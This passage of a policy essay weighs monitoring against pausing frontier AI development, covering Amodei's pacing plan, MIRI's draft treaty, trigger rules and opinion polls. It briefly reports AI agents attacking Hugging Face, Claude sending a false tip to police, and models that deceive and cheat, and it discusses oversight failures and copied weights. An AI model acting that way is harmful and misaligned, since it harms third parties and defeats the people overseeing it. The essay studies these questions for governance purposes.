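AI also changes much faster than weapons did. The 1997 inspection rules for chemical weapons still largely work, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while AI inspectors would have to revise theirs constantly. Inspectors would also be hard to hire, since senior AI engineers can earn several times an arms inspector's salary. International scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the comprehensive nuclear test ban's monitoring system, and an AI agreement could not wait that long.

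Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, verifying AI agreements would be no harder than problems governments have already managed with nuclear weapons. That preparation includes secure ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets. The conclusion applies only to training that needs thousands of specialised chips.

Even with good technology, governments would have to agree on how much doubt to accept, and Daley argues that attempts to reduce doubt could make agreement harder. A country that fears spying will limit what inspectors see, which gives the other country more reason for suspicion. Critics there will then demand more access, which will increase the fear of spying. Better AI could worsen this because it would help inspectors infer a laboratory's plans from harmless-looking records. A country that expects a lasting advantage from winning the AI race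 may also have no reason to accept monitoring.

In an AI agreement, the question comparable to whether to allow three inspections or seven would be what size of secret training run monitors must be able to detect, and how quickly. Whatever size governments chose, a slightly smaller run might escape detection, and opponents of the agreement could point to that run as proof that nobody can verify compliance.

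## Whether monitoring can replace a moratorium

Disputes about how much doubt to accept usually assume that governments should agree to stop something. Some people would instead monitor AI companies while they keep building. Others would slow the companies down, or prohibit the most dangerous development and use monitoring to enforce the ban.

### Monitoring without a slowdown

Emre Kazim's SiliconANGLE guest column *Pacing AI won't solve the governance gap* (2026) makes an economic case for monitoring. Kazim thinks independent verification can work in a market that rewards speed, because a company can let inspectors in and still compete. A collective slowdown requires every competitor to give up possible profits at the same time. Governments would also have to agree on who sets the pace, who decides whether somebody has broken the rules, and what happens if they have. Kazim would still pursue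 international agreements, but doesn't want human safety to depend on them.

Openness has drawbacks for companies too, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. Verification also requires a rule to check compliance against. Kazim's main example is SALT I, in which satellites checked a freeze on missile silos. Without the freeze, the satellites would still have counted new silos, but neither side would have had to stop building them.

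Kazim accepts that governments can regulate what companies build and punish them for breaking the rules. This strengthens the position but also makes it more like a slowdown, because a regulator who blocks a dangerous model restrains its developer, although competitors can carry on.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (AI Snake Oil), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because invention, product development and adoption happen at different speeds. Their main policy is resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from accidents and attacks. They also want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI, which is a good reason to monitor it. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal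 technology.

The incidents of 2026 give this view some support. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents within two days through ordinary security work, and a spam filter caught Claude's false tip to the police. But slow adoption did not protect against the agents, because OpenAI had never released the main model involved. Scher and colleagues at MIRI add that attackers may get ahead of defenders. Even if programmers could eventually secure all critical software, AI systems might learn to attack it first, and some biological weapons may be too hard to defend against at any price.

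### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants companies to slow AI development without stopping it. Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what badly aligned agents might do with greater abilities. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

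The essay proposes three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of advanced AI. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study why and greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for having more time, but it doesn't favour pacing over a pause, because researchers could also study today's models during a pause.

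In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could build AI safely.

thezvi replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause by the United States alone, and asks Amodei to say whether a pause that included every relevant party would be desirable. thezvi also finds no explanation of why Amodei expects safe development to succeed, or how Anthropic would notice if it were wrong.

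The argument from AI's benefits is harder to dismiss. A pause would only delay new medicines, but people who died in the meantime would never get them. Amodei's father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure.

The second essay also outlines a law for frontier companies, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei would also require embedded evaluators at every frontier company and a waiting period before a new model could help build the next one.

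Finally, a government agency would set capability thresholds, and no company could train or release a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power. He opposes a general pause, but the law would let regulators pause training at a single company, which no existing AI law explicitly allows.

### Speed limits on self-improvement

Amodei wants the waiting period to start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. During that time, a much more capable model could be used for safety work but not to help improve future frontier models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

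The wait sets a minimum length for each cycle in which one model helps build the next. A 60-day wait would allow at most six such cycles a year and a 90-day wait at most four, compared with 26 under Anthropic's rule. The limit could matter a great deal if models learned to build their successors in days.

The effect would be much smaller while people still do most of the research. Suppose a company gets a new model every 120 days, and each one makes research 20 per cent faster than the previous one. The company can keep using the old model while it waits to use the new one. A 14-day wait would then slow research by about 2 per cent, a 60-day wait by about 8 per cent and a 90-day wait by 12.5 per cent.

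Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI therefore has a point when he says the proposed periods are too short. He says nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A waiting period also helps only if someone can test the model and act on the results before the period ends.

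### A delay that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and that it was not a response to any incident.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to end the delay. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety work and what counts as research that makes models more capable. The essay doesn't say that anyone will check which jobs used a new model during the wait.

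There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying training a new base model by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But investors can't tell from the prospectus how much safety work the company did during the delay.

METR's six evaluators could check much more. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's claim that such evaluators can verify a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". They could compare the November plan with the training cluster's logs and publish the date the run began. Pacing thus depends on monitoring just as a ban does, and outsiders have little reason to trust a company's promise to slow down until someone independent can confirm it.

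### Prohibition backed by monitoring

Scher and colleagues would halt the most dangerous development now, possibly for decades. They oppose waiting mainly because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. If someone trained one that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its everyday use as well as further training, which would require far more intrusive monitoring. Waiting also gives chips more time to spread and governments more time to build secret data centres.

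The draft agreement uses monitoring to catch secret violations. Monitoring would not stop a government from breaking the rules openly, so the proposal would rely on sanctions and, if necessary, stronger action in that case.

They also worry that a sudden discovery could make the monitoring useless, whereas steady progress would give inspectors at least some warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. After another advance of that size, slightly more than two H100s could do what now takes 16, the number at which their registration rule begins.

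Their ban on some research is meant to prevent this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how inspectors could enforce such a ban but takes no position on which research it should cover. This omission is serious because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train could also help someone build a more powerful general model.

Even supporters of a ban don't expect monitoring to work forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect that researchers will eventually find much more efficient methods or that a rogue group will evade the ban. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, part of the book's online material, they add that a permanent ban would probably require "draconian control" of people's thoughts and activities. They would use the time a ban provides to make future researchers much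 more intelligent through biotechnology, so that they could build superintelligence safely on the first attempt.

Under this plan, the ban would have to last until a speculative technology had worked and the people it helped had grown up and solved the problem. Scher and colleagues suggest other conditions for ending the ban, including an alignment research field with many years of success. They grant that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt that it would be enough.

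In September, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place. To enforce it, officials would need to know which training runs to stop before seeing what they produced.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also from the book's online material, avoids this difficulty. Inspectors would treat any unauthorised training above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This rule would be simple to apply, but it would also prohibit many harmless models.

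### Whether anyone can act in time

For monitoring to prevent a disaster, people have to detect the danger, decide what to do and stop the system before the harm becomes irreversible:

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time until irreversible harm

Suppose that detection takes three months, a decision takes one month, and stopping the work takes another, for a total of five months. If some measure of capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, before the work stops. All these numbers are illustrative.

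| Total delay | Growth if the measure doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| One month | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Five months | 2.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| One year | 8-fold | 64-fold |

Regulators could allow for the delay by acting early. If models became dangerous at 100 points on this scale, a regulator with a five-month delay would have to start a halt at 42 points. If progress became twice as fast, the halt would have to start at 18 points. With a long enough delay, the safe starting point would be below the scores of existing models, and the regulator would need a moratorium immediately.

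Better monitoring only speeds up detection and does not ensure that anyone acts on an alert. In June, OpenAI's staff let a run continue even though they had been alerted promptly. It may also be impossible to stop a model once someone has copied its weights to a place that nobody can find.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the inequality and still be optimistic, because they expect large effects to take decades. Amodei wants to use evaluators to shorten the detection time and slow progress to lengthen the time before harm. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows where the dangerous level is. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to Amodei's plan on similar grounds. According to Common Dreams, they argue that regulators can't reliably judge a model's future dangers, so approving models one by one could give unsafe companies a "stamp of approval".

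A moratorium has to satisfy the same inequality, since someone could break it in secret. But it can leave much more time by setting its limit far below the dangerous level, as MIRI's draft is meant to do.

### Comparing benefits and costs

Speed is only part of the choice, because a moratorium could work better and still cost too much. Let p be the probability of a disaster if nobody intervenes and H the harm it would do, so that the expected loss is pH. A ban prevents a share b of that loss and costs B. Monitoring prevents a share s and costs M. The total expected cost is (1 − b)pH + B with a ban and (1 − s)pH + M with monitoring. Monitoring is therefore the better choice when

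(b − s)pH < B − M

The left side is the extra harm that a ban would prevent, and the right side is its extra cost.

Suppose the probability of harm, p, is 10 per cent and the size of the harm, H, is 1,000 units, so the expected loss is 100 units. Suppose also that a ban would prevent 80 per cent of this loss at a cost of 50 units, while monitoring would prevent 50 per cent at a cost of 5. The ban then prevents 30 more units of expected harm but costs 45 more, so monitoring is better. The two are equally good when p is 15 per cent, and the ban is better when p is higher.

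Each row below changes one number in this example to reflect a dispute between the camps. None of the numbers comes from the camps.

| What someone might argue | Change | Extra harm a ban prevents | Extra cost of a ban | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor: disaster is unlikely | p = 1% | 3 | 45 | Monitoring |
| Amodei: other countries would overtake one that paused alone | b = 55% | 5 | 45 | Monitoring |
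| Scher and colleagues: extinction is far worse than other disasters | H = 10,000 | 300 | 45 | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues: monitors can't recognise danger in time | s = 10% | 70 | 45 | Ban |

The camps disagree less than one might expect about the probability of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues cite many experts who put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, and quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Amodei and MIRI disagree mostly about how much careful development can reduce the risk and how well a worldwide ban would work.

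People also disagree about how much harm a ban would do. Axios reports that roughly 40 per cent of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a sudden halt could hurt people who have never used it. A short pause would do much less harm than decades without better models.

A moratorium needs monitoring too, so B already includes much of M. If both policies needed identical inspections, the cost of monitoring would cancel out and the right side would contain only the benefits lost by not developing AI. In practice, a ban would probably need wider inspections, because it must cover secret sites as well as known companies.

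The formula can't settle the argument, because nobody has good estimates of b and s. It also implies that enough benefits could outweigh a small chance of extinction. Scher and colleagues reject this trade-off and regard even a 10 per cent chance as unacceptable.

When the numbers are this uncertain, it makes sense to prepare for several outcomes. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend that the United States take steps now that would have few downsides if the risks proved overblown but would make a slowdown possible if they proved real. Chip registries and secure inspection methods fit this description because they would make a later moratorium easier to enforce without committing anyone to one.

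### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger rule, such as the loss limit Pachocki proposes, lets companies keep building until a measurement reaches a set level. If everyone accepts that level beforehand, they can decide faster in an emergency because nobody has to settle the argument then.

AI companies already have voluntary if-then commitments. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes them as early, often vague attempts that companies should test and revise as they learn more. Testing and revising may be the fastest way to develop good rules, but a company that can revise a commitment's trigger can also weaken it just before it applies.

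Anthropic's first safety policy shows the danger. In September 2023 the company promised to define its ASL-4 safeguards before releasing a model that needed the level below, ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. By then its policy no longer contained that promise, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that in October 2024 it had changed how the levels worked, and that it had defined the abilities that would require ASL-4. But it had not set out the detailed warning signs it originally promised.

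The choice of trigger matters as much as who can change it. A draft bill that Anthropic promoted in October 2026 would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. According to Tech Trenches, the department would have needed to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people dying or suffering serious injuries. By the time anyone could prove such a risk, it might be too late to stop it. The trigger in Amodei's November proposal would come earlier, but how much earlier is unclear without threshold values.

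A sensitive trigger will sometimes halt safe work. If inspectors checked five companies every month and each check had a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm, they would halt a company by mistake about 1.2 times a year. A second, more careful check that dismissed nine out of ten false alarms would reduce this to about once in eight years.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists such second checks, including sending in inspectors or reading a site's logs, among its open questions. Because a second check takes time, the safest rule would be to pause the work first and let it resume if the alarm proved false. MIRI's draft treaty takes this approach for monitored training runs.

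### Who watches the regulators

Monitoring gives power to the people who do it, and letting them halt development gives them more. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam complains that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep competitors out.

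Limiting the law to frontier companies would spare small ones, but a company trying to catch up would face the full cost of complying just as it became a serious competitor. A regulator could also block a model for political reasons and call the decision a safety measure. Courts, published reasons and a right of appeal would help, although an appeal that took months would be very costly for a developer.

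A ban would require even more surveillance of some people. MIRI's draft treaty suggests that inspectors could track the jobs and whereabouts of scientists who used to do restricted research. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse such powers, but reply that superintelligence developed under current conditions might concentrate power far more, leaving between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They propose international control of the monitoring, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards.

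Their reply is convincing only if superintelligence is likely soon. If it isn't, a ban would create surveillance powers to prevent a concentration of power that might never have happened. Monitoring a few companies seems less dangerous for ordinary people, as long as inspectors examine how the companies build models and don't read users' conversations.

### Countries and companies that stay outside

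Every approach has trouble with those who refuse to take part. Voluntary monitoring covers only companies that let evaluators in, and Amodei accepts that a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. This is a major reason to make the rules law.

A pause by one country is even weaker. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing to stop other countries, one of those countries would probably catch up within a couple of years.

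The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes how a coalition could get other countries to join. Members would share computing clusters for beneficial uses of AI, and poorer members would get help paying for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and members could ban imports of their AI services. This would work best if the coalition included the few countries that make advanced chips, because outsiders would then struggle to replace their old chips.

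The team acknowledges that problems remain. A few researchers who moved abroad could greatly help another country's project. A country might also rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could succeed before anyone stopped it, and others might then abandon the agreement and join the race.

The draft treaty would allow cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, if there was credible evidence of a prohibited project. The threat might deter a small country, but it would be extremely dangerous to carry out against one with nuclear weapons. The evidence would also have to be much better than satellites and electricity records can provide.

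### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, and the share who think so hardly changed during 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63 per cent in February, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that an Associated Press and NORC survey found 64 per cent in the autumn.

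Views on what to do about AI depend on the question asked. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports a Public First survey for Politico, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* describes a Data for Progress poll, and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports the network's own survey.

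| Poll | Sample | Question, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% didn't know |
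| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |

The 20-point gap between the two questions about a pause probably has several causes. Data for Progress asked about a specific bill that combined a temporary pause with a ban on superintelligence, while Public First offered continued development as an alternative. One poll also sampled likely voters, while the other sampled adults in general.

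Public First asked the same question of more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Support for a pause in the six countries ranged from 45.1 to 50.8 per cent, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). People who chose a pause agreed that AI was already advanced enough and that further improvement should wait.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September, in which very few wanted to stop AI development completely and most preferred to slow it down. Yet most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, which would be hard to do during a slowdown unless China slowed down too.

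Superintelligence is less popular than AI in general. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of US voters in an October study opposed companies building superintelligence.

Independent oversight has the broadest support. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 86 per cent of respondents backed independent safety standards for AI companies. However, people can support both such standards and a pause, and none of these results comes from a direct choice between a pause and continued development under close inspection.
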